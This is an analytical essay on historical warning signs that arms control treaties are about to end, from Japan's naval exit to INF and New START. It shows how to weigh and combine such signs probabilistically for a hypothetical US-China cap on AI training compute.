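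The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of developing a forbidden missile, but stayed in the treaty and tried to change Russia's behaviour. In December 2017 Congress authorised research on a similar American missile, which the treaty allowed as long as there were no flight tests. The Pentagon called the situation "untenable" in its nuclear review on 2 February 2018, exactly a year before the United States gave notice that it would leave. That April John Bolton, who had argued for leaving the treaty as early as 2011, became President Trump's national security adviser. Trump announced on 20 October that the United States would leave, 105 days before the notice.

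New START ended without a withdrawal notice, but Russia suspended it almost three years before it expired. The treaty had capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550, according to The Strategist's *Weakening nuclear arms control increases risks of crisis escalation*. Russia set a condition for returning to talks that no offer on warhead or missile numbers could have met. Time quoted the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, as saying that dialogue was impossible unless the United States changed its "deeply, fundamentally hostile course towards Russia".

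In the last months of New START, the lack of an American reply to a Russian offer was a more useful warning sign than Trump's friendly remark about it. In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to keep to the main limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me", but apparently never answered the offer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START* (Sasipornkarn, 2026) reports that he said in January 2026, "If it expires, it expires". The treaty lapsed on 5 February, and he called for a better one the same day. His administration wanted China in any new talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

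Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they would leave the landmine convention, and Finland and Poland followed that summer. The Baltic and Polish defence ministers had jointly recommended leaving on 18 March, 101 days before the first notices. An earlier hint came in July 2024, when Lithuania's parliament voted to leave the similar ban on cluster munitions.

The landmine case is the weakest comparison for an agreement between two rivals. Lippert describes arms control between adversaries as a kind of contract that a state can reasonably leave if its rival substantially breaks the terms. A universal ban tries to set a norm, so leaving because someone else broke it may only weaken the norm further. The five countries were reacting to Russia, which had never joined the convention, and the convention stayed in force for the other members.

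### When the signs appeared and limits survived

The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva in June 1927 to limit cruisers and other smaller warships, but ended the talks in August without an agreement. The Americans wanted a moderate number of large cruisers with 8-inch guns. The British wanted many more ships, most of them smaller, to protect their trade routes. Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, opposed committing Britain to naval parity with the United States. Lord Cecil, a British delegate who strongly favoured limitation, resigned from the Cabinet. In February 1929 Congress authorised 15 new cruisers and an aircraft carrier.

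An observer that month could reasonably have expected a naval race between the Americans and the British. But Herbert Hoover became president in March and Ramsay MacDonald became prime minister in June. Both wanted an agreement, and their governments signed the London treaty 32 months after the Geneva conference failed.

The signs looked worse in the early 1980s. In January 1983 Reagan dismissed Eugene Rostow, the head of the American arms control agency. In November the United States began placing new missiles in Western Europe, in response to Soviet missiles aimed at the region. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on those weapons and refused to return unless the Americans withdrew theirs. Four years later the two governments signed the INF Treaty, which abolished these missiles on both sides.

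The terms of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty show that a sweeping demand is not always a sign that a government will leave an agreement. In 1981 Reagan proposed that neither side should have any land-based intermediate-range missiles, and many Western critics thought he had chosen an offer that Moscow was bound to refuse. Moscow did refuse it at first, but it became the basis of the treaty after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Japan's demand for equality in 1934 was just as sweeping, but no comparable change of leadership followed in Washington or London before the deadline.

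Sorting history into good and bad periods can easily hide agreements signed soon after hostile years. Lippert classifies the outlook in each period since 1919 as optimistic or negative, and counts 29 of 37 agreements in the optimistic periods. He puts the INF Treaty in an optimistic period that starts in 1987, the year it was signed, and also classes the outlook in 1930 as optimistic. Those labels may be correct for the day of signing, but they leave out the years just before it.

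Five years before New START expired, there were warning signs that turned out to be a false alarm. The Trump administration wanted to renegotiate the treaty instead of extending it, and had already left the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. According to the Miller Center's *Can the future of arms control be found in its past?*, experts were writing about the "death" of arms control. President Biden took office 16 days before New START was due to expire, and agreed to a five-year extension as one of his first national security acts.

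### Which signs were peculiar to Japan

Nobody in the modern cases attacked a person for making or defending an arms agreement, so such violence looks peculiar to Japan. There was also none in the three cases where the agreement survived, but that is little evidence of its value as a warning sign, because political murder of this kind is rare everywhere.

Osumi retired officers who would normally have kept their posts for years. In the United States, most of the people running arms control change after an election, and the new ones may already want to leave a treaty. The general sign is a change in who decides, although such a change can also save a treaty. Elections helped to end the ABM Treaty but also saved New START in 2021.

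A public rejection of the limits came before every ending. Apart from New START, where Russia's suspension came much earlier, the gap between a clear public statement and the notice was between 73 and 226 days:

- Japan, from Yamamoto's interview in London: 73 days.
- The landmine convention: 101 days.
- The INF Treaty: 105 days.
- The ABM Treaty: 226 days.

Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a government that intends to leave often acts within eight months of saying so. If a year passes after such a statement without a notice of withdrawal, a monitor should probably bring its estimate of the chance of withdrawal back down.

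Buildups appeared in some form in every case, including the three agreements that survived, so they did not distinguish the agreements that ended from those that lasted. Plans to do something the agreement prohibited were a slightly better sign. Only the ABM Treaty was a clear case, because Congress had put the plan into law.

The modern endings also share a feature missing from the Japanese list, a threat from a state outside the agreement. The Bush administration justified missile defence by pointing to countries such as North Korea. Trump complained that the INF Treaty did not bind China, and he wanted China included in any successor to New START. Experts cited in The New Arab's *New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms* expect China's nuclear buildup to add to a new arms race. The Baltic states and Poland feared Russia.

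For a cap on training compute between the United States and China, the closest equivalent would be a company in a third country training models above the cap. This sign also gives false alarms, because the United States and Russia extended New START even though China was outside it.

The Strategist argues that arms control broke down because states chose to leave, not because the system had stopped working. That fits the ABM Treaty well but the INF Treaty less well, because Russia had deployed a missile that the American government and NATO said the INF Treaty banned. Inspectors would want to distinguish dissatisfaction from cheating. A government unhappy with a working agreement might accept better terms, but better terms would not help if the other side is cheating.

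### What comparative studies have found

Qualitative comparative analysis is a method for studying a few dozen cases. Researchers record which conditions are present in each case, then look for combinations that always, or nearly always, occur with the same result. It suits arms control because there are too few treaties for most statistical methods and because different combinations can lead to the same result.

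One analysis covers 24 American decisions on arms control treaties from 1963 to 2021. The United States supported an agreement in 15 cases and withdrew, refused to sign or failed to ratify in the other nine. The analysis tests four conditions: a Republican president, a strong group of conservative Republican senators, a treaty that gave a rival an advantage or did not bind it, and a decision made after the Cold War.

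Two combinations of conditions led to American opposition. Under Democratic presidents, treaties failed when Americans saw them as unequal, as with the 1996 nuclear test ban, which the Senate rejected in 1999. Republican presidents opposed treaties when conservative senators were strong, which accounts for Trump's withdrawals from the INF and Open Skies treaties. These two combinations, together with two that led to American support, explain 21 of the 24 decisions. The withdrawal from the ABM Treaty is one of the three exceptions, because the United States concluded two other treaties under the same conditions.

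A monitor can observe all four conditions without secret information. But the analysis includes only occasions when the United States made a decision, and leaves out the years when it simply stayed in a treaty. In 2008, with a Republican president and a strong conservative group in the Senate, the United States refused to join the ban on cluster munitions but stayed in the INF and Open Skies treaties. Counting such years would make the combination a much weaker warning, though still a relevant one, because only Republican presidents withdrew from treaties already in force.

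Lippert studied agreements on conventional arms in Europe. Of 37 that took effect after 1918, he judges 18 successful, four partly successful and ten failures, while political change overtook the other five. In one chapter he scored 19 agreements on how much authority they gave to an outside body, such as an international organisation. He expected agreements that gave more authority to succeed more often, but the correlation was only 0.12. Success seemed more closely linked to the involvement of other states. Other states were involved in eight of the nine successful agreements, and the only failures they were involved in were the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine. Their involvement may not have caused the success, because they may have chosen to help with agreements that already had good prospects.

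Another chapter uses qualitative comparative analysis on 22 agreements, with four conditions: authority given to an outside body, limits on a country's whole force, a demilitarised area, and rivalry between great powers. One combination leading to failure was great-power rivals limiting their whole forces, with no demilitarised area and little outside authority. It describes four entries in his data:

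- the London naval treaties, which he combines into one case;
- the 1935 agreement that limited the German navy to 35 per cent of the British one;
- the INF Treaty;
- the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which capped tanks, aircraft and other heavy weapons.

The pattern is not exact. Lippert scores the INF Treaty 0.6 out of 1 for success and the 1990 treaty 0.4, because both worked for years. The Kosovo, Georgia and Minsk agreements had identical conditions, yet he counts the first two as successes and Minsk as a failure.

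The hypothetical cap of 10²⁷ operations has the same combination of features. It would bind two rival great powers across their whole territory, and the two would inspect each other with no outside body involved. A monitor should therefore start with a fairly high estimate of the chance that the agreement will end, before seeing any warning sign.

We can roughly estimate how often arms agreements end from seven of them. These are Lippert's four, counting only the 1930 treaty for London, plus the Washington treaty, the ABM Treaty and New START. Together they operated for about 114 years before they ended or, in the case of the 1990 treaty, before Russia suspended it in 2007. That is a rate of about 12 per cent every two years, which is too high because it leaves out agreements that ran their course and had successors. Including one of those, the START treaty in force from 1994 to 2009, lowers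 the rate to about 11 per cent, still about twice the 5 per cent used earlier as an illustration.

### How to combine signs

In the earlier example, a sign with a likelihood ratio of 4 raised the chance of an ending from 5 to 17 per cent. A second sign with the same ratio can raise it much further, but only if the two signs are independent. Signs are independent if seeing one does not make the other more likely, both among agreements that end and among those that last.

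In the same example of 1,000 agreements, 50 end within two years. Each sign appears before 80 per cent of the endings and in 20 per cent of the 950 agreements that last. If the signs are independent within each group, both appear before 64 per cent of the endings, or 32, and in 4 per cent of the agreements that last, or 38. An agreement with both signs therefore has a 32 in 70 chance of ending within two years, or about 46 per cent.

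If one event always produces both signs, they appear together in 40 of the agreements that end and 190 of those that last, the same numbers as for one sign alone. The chance that an agreement showing both signs will end is therefore still 17 per cent.

Most real signs fall between these extremes. The table gives the odds that an agreement ends rather than survives. In the partly related case, once the first sign has appeared, the second is 1.5 times as common when an agreement is going to end as when it is going to survive.

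| What the monitor sees | Odds of an ending | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One sign | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Two signs with one cause | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Two partly related signs | 6 to 19 | 24% |
| Two independent signs | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| One sign present and an independent one absent | 1 to 19 | 5% |

In this example, the absent sign in the last row exactly cancels a present one, so a monitor who counts only the signs that are present will overestimate the danger.

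### How many separate signs Japan gave

In Japan, the retirements, the Naval General Staff's new powers, the navy's pamphlets and the demand for equality all had the same cause, the fleet faction's rise within the navy. Counting them as four independent warnings would have overstated the evidence.

Four independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would raise a 5 per cent chance to 93 per cent. If all four signs had a single cause, they would raise it only to 17 per cent. The right figure was probably between these, because each sign also gave observers new information about how far the faction had got. For example, the demand for equality in October 1934 showed that the faction had won the government's support, which the retirements had not shown.

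Shipbuilding was more independent of the fleet faction's rise, because the treaty's supporters had also wanted more ships, but a buildup is weak evidence anyway. The murders were partly independent too, since the killers were civilian extremists and junior officers, not the faction's leaders. The navy's leniency towards Inukai's killers was part of the faction's rise.

Maurer and Maurer (2023) suggest a deeper cause in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*. Like Grew in 1934, they think Japan's naval leaders doubted that American politicians had the will to build a large fleet. If so, American weakness explains both the faction's success and its demands, so even fewer of the signs are independent.

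Japan's demands hardened after the American buildup had begun, which is evidence against this as a full explanation. Maurer and Maurer argue that Roosevelt at first confirmed Japanese doubts by holding back, even after Japan had left the London conference. Japanese officers may also have discounted the Vinson-Trammell Act because it provided no funding. Records of how the Naval General Staff judged the act would help settle the question.

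For an AI agreement, the practical test is whether one decision could have produced all the signs. If a new American president replaced the negotiators, called for American dominance in AI and ordered a larger data-centre programme, those three events would mostly be one sign, and the election would already have revealed much of it. If the Chinese government then stopped responding on the incident channel for its own reasons, that would be a second sign.

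### The cost of acting on a score

In the example, an alarm based on two independent signs would still be false more than half the time, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows over time. If a sign appears in 20 per cent of lasting agreements in any two-year period, and the periods are independent, a lasting agreement has a 67 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in ten years. Requiring two independent signs reduces this to 18 per cent, but raises the share of endings missed from 20 to 36 per cent. After several false alarms, officials may also ignore a real one.

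A precaution is worth taking when the probability that the agreement will end is above C ÷ (C + S), where C is the precaution's cost if the agreement lasts and S is its net saving if the agreement ends. If a precaution saves four times what it costs, the threshold is 20 per cent, so one sign, which puts the probability at 17 per cent, is not quite enough. If it saves nine times its cost, the threshold is 10 per cent and one sign is enough. Drafting a successor agreement is cheap enough to be worthwhile at almost any probability, while a crash programme to build data centres is not.

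Another problem is that governments can manipulate a published score. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. A government that knows a monitor counts the negotiators still in post can keep them there and stop consulting them. It can also deliberately produce a warning sign by staging a public quarrel to win concessions. Reassuring statements can be easy to make, as when Russia offered to observe New START's limits without verification.

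Signs that are hard to fake are more reliable. A government that admits inspectors on short notice gives up some secrecy each time, whereas a friendly speech commits it to very little. A monitor could also make faking harder by keeping the exact weights private or changing some of the indicators every year. But outsiders can't check private weights as easily, and the monitor could adjust them after the event to look more accurate. It could reduce that risk by publishing a hash of the weights in advance, as with the forecasts.

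A precaution does the most harm when the other side sees it as preparation to leave. Suppose, using invented figures, that the loss from an unprepared ending is 100 and preparing reduces it to 60. If the chance of an ending is 17 per cent either way, preparing lowers the expected loss from 17 to about 10. But if the preparations alarm the other side and raise the chance to 30 per cent, the expected loss is 18, slightly worse than doing nothing. Including the expense of the precaution itself would make the result worse.

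Maurer and Maurer argue the opposite, that major breakthroughs have depended on rivals' fear of American power. They advise the United States to strengthen its forces now as the best way to reach limits later. The 1921 conference supports them, because both British and Japanese leaders feared losing a building race. So does the INF Treaty, which the Soviets signed after walking out of earlier talks over the deployment of American missiles. Japan's exit is evidence against them, since American building after 1933 did not persuade the Japanese navy to accept a ratio again.

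The difference is probably due to who held power in the rival government. Kato Tomosaburo and Gorbachev both wanted to escape the cost of an arms race, and both could make their governments accept limits. By 1934, officers who shared Kato Tomosaburo's views were losing their posts. A threat to outbuild a rival helps those of its officials who already want a deal, so a monitor should check that they are still in office before recommending such a threat.

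Under a compute cap, this would affect the order in which the United States took precautions. It could first ask China for an extra inspection, test the incident channel and train more of its own inspectors, since none of these would reduce China's computing power. Tightening chip controls would reduce it, and Chinese officials who had defended the cap would then have to explain at home why they had accepted the cap.
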